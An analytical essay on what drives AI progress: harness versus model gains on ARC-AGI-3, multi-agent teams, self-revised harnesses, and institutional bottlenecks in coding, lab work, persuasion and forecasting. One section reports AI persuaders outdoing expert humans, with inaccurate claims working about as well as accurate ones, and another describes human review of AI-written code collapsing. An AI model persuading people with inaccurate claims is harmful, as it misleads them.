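Accounts of AI progress usually divide it among hardware, spending and algorithms, instead of separating models from tools and teams. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows tenfold a year. They multiply yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms, which gives 11.25, and round down. Because the factors multiply, we can measure each one's share of the growth by comparing logarithms, which gives 17 per cent for hardware, 38 per cent for spending and 45 per cent for algorithms. Algorithms may contribute more. Another estimate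 the paper cites has them improving sixfold a year, which would raise their share to 58 per cent and total growth to more than 22-fold.

None of the three factors corresponds neatly to brains or culture. A new algorithm changes a model's design, much as a mutation might change a brain, but most of the gains came from many small improvements by researchers who built on one another's work. Spending can buy a larger model, which resembles a larger brain, or more copies of a model, which resemble a larger population. The model itself is also partly culture. Training on human writing sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and Evans and colleagues call each weight "a compressed residue of communicative exchange". A child has a brain before she reads anything, but nobody can test a language model apart from human writing, because training on that writing produces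 the model.

The three factors also leave out the harness. To see how much a harness adds, we need to compare results from the same model on the same tasks with different harnesses.

### One model, two harnesses

The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of possible actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal. *VISTA* (2026) explains that an AI earns full credit for a level if it finishes in as many actions as a typical first-time human player, slightly more credit if it takes fewer actions, and less if it takes more. It earns nothing for a level it doesn't finish, and later levels count for more.

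ARC Prize's standard harness gives the model very little help. It shows the model a record of its past moves and visible replies, and the model can use those replies to leave notes for itself. The harness deletes the model's private reasoning after every move and drops the oldest part of the record when it gets too long. A second harness uses the features each model's developer built for managing long conversations. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the private reasoning and replaces old moves with a summary.

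ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's newest model in September 2026, at six settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | OpenAI's context management (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

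When the benchmark came out in March, the best score on the standard harness was about 0.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize's paper. The rise to 62.7 per cent in six months comes mostly from changes in the models, such as larger training runs, new methods and perhaps practice on similar games. It also reflects better use of the one tool the harness provides. Astra wrote its notes in its own compact algebraic shorthand, which ARC Prize found more precise than other models' notes. The comparison assumes that the harness stayed much the same, but its code was still changing in September.

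The other gap, between the two columns, comes from changing the harness while keeping the model fixed. At maximum effort it is 36 points, slightly less than the headline figures of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent suggest, because those come from different effort settings. Comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is more misleading. Sol used the standard harness, so that comparison attributes the whole difference to the model when the harness changed too. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had made this mistake.

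The 36 points are better counted as a gain in individual cognition than as a gain from tools, so they are not good evidence for the importance of culture. A human player remembers what she was thinking ten moves ago, and that memory is part of her individual cognition. The standard harness discards the model's earlier reasoning, and the second harness keeps it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) adds that the company trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness also puts them in unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but experiments on other companies' models also show how much this kind of forgetting hurts performance.

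### What the harness was supplying

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, distinguished between forgetting that a model can recover from and forgetting that it can't. He built short artificial tasks in which a model saw a fact early on and needed it after the harness had dropped it. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, succeeded in all 200 trials of the tasks that let it look the fact up again. When it couldn't look the fact up, it succeeded in 15 of 200, about what it would get by guessing among the ten options. A small Claude model from Anthropic had 200 successes when it could look the fact up and none when it couldn't.

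He then broke down the gap between ARC Prize's two harnesses, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. The full gap was 63 points.

| Change to the standard harness | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Summaries of old moves, without the invitation to take notes | 43% |
| Summaries, with the invitation to take notes | 86% |
| Summaries and replay of the model's private reasoning, without the invitation | 100% |

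Notes added 43 percentage points to what summaries recovered, and replaying the reasoning added 57. Together they exceed the remaining gap because their benefits overlap. These figures come from one run per game, so a few lucky runs could change them a good deal. Still, Astra's results suggest the same thing. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet the second harness raised its score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain presumably came from keeping track of old moves.

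### Why the gains don't divide

The credit for a better score depends on which change we count first. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent with ARC Prize's harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept its reasoning and summarised old moves. Going from Sol on the plain harness to Astra on the better one adds 85 points. If the harness changes first, it gets 25 of these points and the model gets 60. If the model changes first, the harness gets 36 and the model 49. (The sum is only illustrative, because Sol played the public games and Astra played hidden ones.)

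Harnesses that people designed for these games had an even larger effect. *Schema* (2026) has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. Scores on the public games rose from 1.2–20.2 per cent to 86.1–99.2 per cent with the same models. Sol cleared all 25 games this way, and 15 with Codex, OpenAI's ordinary harness for programming.

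A better harness can therefore raise a fixed model's score across nearly the whole scale, and better models raised the score by more than 60 points with a fixed harness. These gains add up to more than the whole scale, so they can't be separate shares of one total. Models and harnesses partly substitute for each other, so a good enough version of either leaves little for the other to add.

Scores on the public games also overstate how good such harnesses are, because the harness designers could study those games and adjust the software to them. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that when an engineer inspects a system's failures and redesigns its tools, the improvement is in the engineer's understanding. In that case, the higher score partly reflects accumulated human capability that someone has built into the machine by hand.

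More machinery doesn't always help, either. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry in its competition whose best run had all its extra machinery switched off. Lencevicius recounts that another competitor added layers to a harness one at a time and found that almost none improved on the baseline.

If tools matter this much, a single number for a model's ability should become less informative. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a general factor in AI test scores, like the *g* that psychologists find in people. One factor accounted for 92 per cent of the variation across four tests among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among models from late 2024 onward. Krakauer links the fall to a shift of reasoning from models to tools. However, the later group contains only four models, and some tests had become so easy that scores bunched near the top,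 which can weaken correlations between tests even if models work the same way as before.

### Debate inside one model

A single model may also contain something like a group. Evans and colleagues rely on this idea when they argue that intelligence is social. Their evidence comes from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026). *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* examines several models' written reasoning on 8,262 problems, using another model to check for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and disagreements. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, was 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. The difference remained after they controlled for the length of the text.

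That shows only that reasoning and conversation go together. To test whether one causes the other, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity in a small model that accompanies words like "Oh!" in dialogue. They strengthened it while the model played a game of combining a few numbers to reach a target, and the model's success rate rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. When they pushed the pattern the other way, the success rate fell to 23.8 per cent.

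Strengthening the pattern also made the model check its answers about six more times per problem, so checking may explain more of the improvement than debate does. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate statistically that most of the improvement was a direct effect of the pattern, but their estimate depends on assumptions about what causes what.

Their training experiments also had mixed results. They first trained a small model on either dialogues or monologues about the same problems, then rewarded it for correct answers in the number game. After 40 rounds of this second stage, the dialogue version solved 38 per cent of the problems and the monologue version 28 per cent. A third version, trained on neither, eventually caught up with the dialogue version, so in this model the dialogues sped up learning but didn't improve the final result. This third version also began to question and contradict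 itself during training, without being rewarded for it. In a second small model, the monologue version stayed far behind, solving 18 per cent of the problems compared with 40 per cent for the dialogue version.

All the "voices" in these experiments come from one set of weights, so the gain is in a single system, even if the habit of arguing came from human writing. Similarly, a person who argues with herself before deciding improves her own cognition without enlarging her society. The experiments don't support the further claim that progress will spread across many independent systems. James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas worked on both the experiments and the essay, so the two are not independent sources of support.

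### When several agents beat one

A real group of agents has to pass messages, which takes time and loses information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by different researchers, tested whether the benefits of a group outweigh these drawbacks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents worked under a coordinator, debated as equals, or did some of both. The experiment covered 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Teams had the same tools and total computing budget as the single agent.

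| Task | Solved by one agent (%) | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | +81% | +57% |
| Searching the web | 31.8 | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2 | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams of agents did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent. Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news, and a coordinator can combine what they find. Crafting in Minecraft is a sequence of short steps. The teams had one agent look up a recipe and another check the supplies, although a single agent could do both almost instantly. The messages between agents used up computing that they needed for planning.

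Coordination also affected how mistakes spread. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that agents working separately multiplied errors about 17-fold compared with one agent, while teams with a coordinator multiplied them about fourfold, because the coordinator could catch some errors before they reached the final answer.

They also find that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent solves more than about 45 per cent of a task. If so, better models will make teams less useful on any given task. But the threshold is an average with large exceptions. On the financial tasks, OpenAI's models solved 46.5 per cent as single agents and 79 per cent in teams with a coordinator.

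Because the budget was fixed, the experiment tests whether dividing the same amount of work among more agents helps, not what happens when a company adds agents and computers together. Its teams also had at most about four agents, so the results are little evidence about the societies of millions that Evans and colleagues imagine.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested larger groups of agents on building web applications. The amount of text each agent processed fell until there were about eight agents, then rose as coordination took up more of the work. Because this doesn't measure the quality of the applications, eight may not be the best number for someone who cares mainly about quality.

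### Improving what earlier versions built

For human culture, the important question was whether each generation could improve what it inherited. AI systems do build on their own work within a task. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on ARC-AGI-3 when a system could revise its own memory and tools during a game. The comparison included a version whose harness stayed fixed, to separate the benefit of these revisions from that of more computing time.

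Carrying the improvement over to new tasks is harder. Lehmann and Vahdati asked models to build a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, try it on five games, and revise it twice based on the results, without human edits. They ran this process 27 times with nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, and tested every version on 20 games that were not used for the revisions.

The average score rose by 8.4 points on the five practice games. On the other 20 games it rose by 2.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to 7.4. Fifteen of the 27 harnesses got better on these games and 12 got worse. This result is compatible with no benefit on the other games, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one.

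The models never kept the old harness when a revision looked doubtful, although they could have copied it without effort or loss. Such copying is supposed to be one of the great advantages of machines over people. When Lehmann and Vahdati went back and picked whichever of the three versions had scored best on the practice games, the gain on the other games rose to 4.5 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.7.

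Henrich's model of copying suggests why this helps. The model depends on learners choosing the best of many earlier attempts, but each of these harnesses had only one predecessor. There were also only two revisions. Lehmann and Vahdati cite a longer experiment that carried out 39 of 40 planned updates, while success on new tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points. In another experiment they cite, which had explicit rules about which changes to accept, improvements carried over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds.

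## How far human institutions limit what capable AI can change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people owe their power mainly to tools and institutions. If so, a very capable AI system should change little until those tools and institutions change too. Testing this requires cases where researchers measured an AI system's abilities separately from its effects.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast that AI will take decades to change society partly on the history of electricity. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recount that electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factories gained little until their owners rebuilt them around production lines and reorganised the work. Similarly, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it was used in only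 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

Software developers have adopted AI much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which over 70 per cent of developers said they used AI daily. If AI's effects on software are still small, the main reason can't be that developers haven't started using it.

### From lines of code to finished programs

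In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

One study covered three generations of AI coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents carry out tasks alone. With all three, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes) but only 30 per cent more releases (finished versions for users).

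Those totals add up effects that Demirer and colleagues estimated separately for each generation. The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release. If agents are left out of the figure for commits too, commits rise by about 145 per cent, still nearly five times the rise in releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of the work combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier output is multiplied by *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

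(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how much the earlier output matters. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of that output can make up for a lack of human effort. When *σ* is zero, more output can't make up for it at all, just as extra car bodies can't make up for missing engines. The best fit to the autocomplete results has *θ* at about 0.75 and *σ* at about 0.25, so *ρ* is −3.

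Applying the formula at each stage gives the last two columns below. The final column assumes developers could produce unlimited code.

| Stage | Observed rise with autocomplete (%) | Rise in the model (%) | Rise in the model with unlimited code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228.2 | 228.2 (starting value) | Unlimited |
| Files changed | 50.8 | 54.5 | 58.7 |
| Commits | 35.9 | 30.2 | 31.7 |
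| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 11.0 | 19.2 | 20.0 |
| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 13.0 | 13.5 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

In the model, unlimited code would raise releases by 9.5 per cent, hardly more than the 9.1 per cent that autocomplete already gives. If the model is right, a tool that only writes code could raise releases very little further, however good it became.

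Demirer and colleagues say the model is very simplified, and they fitted its two parameters to only five results. Newer, interactive agents have already raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice the maximum the model allows with unlimited code, so they must also help with later stages. Human bottlenecks therefore limit a particular kind of tool, and a tool that can do more of the work may avoid some of them.

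More releases don't necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The additional apps may have been poor, or people may have had no time for more apps, and the data don't distinguish between these explanations. Agents had been widely available for only about a year, so some apps that will succeed may not yet have had time to attract users.

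### A company that changed its own rules

The company that He and colleagues studied tried to remove its bottlenecks. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to double within a year the number of pull requests they completed, and the company gave them unlimited use of commercial AI tools. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

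It's less clear how much of this rise AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 per cent at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two other methods, which compared AI users only with developers who hadn't yet started using AI, gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent over the whole period. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

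The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But nobody measured what the extra code was worth. Monthly spending on one of the tools, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, which was not clearly different from zero. Older projects may depend more on knowledge nobody wrote down, but the newer ones also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference instead.

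The company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.

Something similar has happened in open-source software. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of accepted pull requests made by people working with AI received no outside review or comment.

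Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated this, writing that if a person has to approve every AI decision, people tend to approve without properly checking, or competitors with less safe systems win. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. The company's experience supports their warning, but it weakens the idea that institutions will reliably slow AI down. Human review limited the company's output only while managers insisted on it, and they relaxed it within months. The share of changes that engineers had to undo did not rise afterwards, but this crude measure would miss many security flaws and future maintenance problems.

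### Skill at the laboratory bench

Software is an easy case for AI because the whole product is text, while laboratory work also takes practical skill that is hard to put into words. In a randomised trial, Hong and colleagues (2026) had beginners attempt a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with language models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many people completed the whole series.

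That fits Magnus Vinding's view that a newcomer has to learn such skills by repeated practice. But the trial tested beginners who got advice from chatbots, and AI may acquire tacit skills in other ways. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as big as Germany, its largest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith thinks no one at Zeiss could explain how the company makes them so smooth, because many employees each know different tricks. He suggests that a factory could record its workers with cameras and sensors, and AI could use the recordings to find improvements.

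Nobody has shown that this works at a company like Zeiss. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models either, so it is unknown whether better advice would now make a difference.

### Whether people are already near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has little room to improve on people in some tasks, even where institutions don't limit it. Chance limits how well anyone can do these tasks, and they think people are already close to that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and have simple software to help them. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

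*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

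| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

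The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It replied in less than a second and averaged 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

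This damages the claim that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text. It also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human slowness matters in few tasks besides chess, because here it seems to have decided the result. The tie at human speed partly supports them, though, because it gives no sign that the AI argued better when it could not also argue faster. (The AI's instructions were to persuade by giving information, so another approach might have worked better in short messages.)

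The exact prediction about persuasion is still untested, because changing one's mind about a policy is not acting against one's own interests. The fourth experiment came closer to testing it. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with AI or with a professional canvasser. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people could give up £20, because people often donate to charity willingly, and the fourth experiment is an even weaker test because only £1 was at stake.

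The experiments also compared AI with individuals, whereas the prediction about trained people mainly concerns teams with software. A team that could send prepared facts quickly might close much of the gap. The effects of both AI and human persuasion also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

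### Forecasting contests in 2026

Forecasters usually give probabilities, and a common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. The people with the best records are called superforecasters.

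AI came close to superforecasters during 2026. In March, superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that, as of May, AI was approaching the combined forecast of users on Metaculus, a forecasting website, but was still far behind the site's professionals.

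A tournament ranking can make AI look better than this. In the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a program built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130, in the top 3 per cent, but many of those below it probably ranked lower because they had answered few questions. Among the 54 most active forecasters, it also came 33rd, which is below the middle.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. For the first time, one system also ranked above them on "market questions", which come from public forecasting sites and are meant to need more judgement than questions drawn from regular statistics.

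Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. The human forecasts dated from July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. One model's forecasts also correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so it may mostly have repeated other people's judgements.

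Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend its forecasters, but its objection about the questions is fair. The objection also matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. Even if the July result holds up, a tie is consistent with that prediction. Nothing has contradicted the prediction so far, but it hasn't been tested on its own terms. According to Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, none of the leading AI companies had accepted its open invitation to compete directly against its superforecasters.

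Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to have published a reply to either the persuasion or the forecasting results. Their essay leaves them a possible defence, because they say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poorly calibrated probabilities or limited patience. If they also count slow typing as a minor weakness, the persuasion result would be only weak evidence against their prediction, but the prediction would be much harder to refute.

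### Delay or diminishing returns

AI's economic effects have been modest given how much AI systems can do. Noahpinion sets out two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions. If she is right, the effects should grow as institutions adapt. François Chollet suspects that intelligence has diminishing returns. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, since a nearly round ball can't get much rounder.

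Chaotic systems show how such a limit could arise. Suppose a small error in measuring the weather doubles every day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A cleverer forecaster with the same measurements might gain even less. Extra intelligence would add little here even to a single decision, so this argument differs from the claim that research gets harder as easy ideas run out.

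We can separate the explanations by keeping the AI the same and checking whether its effect grows with time. Demirer and colleagues provide a small example. The model behind GitHub's autocomplete tool did not change during their study period in 2022, and its effect on commits did not grow after the first weeks. But the effect of Claude Code rose sharply when a better model, Opus 4.5, came out. This suggests that better models were still bringing large gains in coding, and that individual developers gained little from practice alone. However, 30 weeks is too short for a company to reorganise its work, and factories took decades to reorganise around electricity.

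At the company He and colleagues studied, by contrast, developers' gains kept growing as they used AI more. However, the researchers could not separate this growth from the effect of better models. When they tested for an effect from an imaginary model release in August 2025, they found one as large as the effects of the real releases.

It would also help to compare better and worse models on tasks where no institution delays the result. Forecasting is a good choice because scoring a forecast requires no factory, customer or official approval. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* predicts that we will learn within a year or two whether the best human forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can predict. They probably are if AI levels off at or slightly above their level, and they aren't if it keeps improving well past them.

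A limit in forecasting would not show that other fields have one. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* accepts that people may be close to the ceiling in forecasting but expects AI to become far better than people at most other things. Mathematics and programming already look different, since a correct proof does not depend on chance. To show a general limit, the same comparison would have to cover several fields, such as medical diagnosis and engineering design, with every model given the same information.

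Some institutional bottlenecks disappear once a company reorganises or a machine can do the next step. Others may last because people want them to, as when the law requires a human judge or a patient has to consent to an experiment. If AI keeps getting better at a task but its effects stay small for decades, lasting bottlenecks would explain this better than temporary delays or diminishing returns.

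AI could have large effects even if returns to intelligence diminish. Smith points out that companies could still run more copies of an AI. A billion machines, each no cleverer than a good engineer, could therefore change the economy a great deal, provided that enough of the remaining work did not have to wait for people. Smith also thinks that some natural processes may follow patterns too complicated for any person to grasp, as human language seems to, and that AI could still learn to use them.
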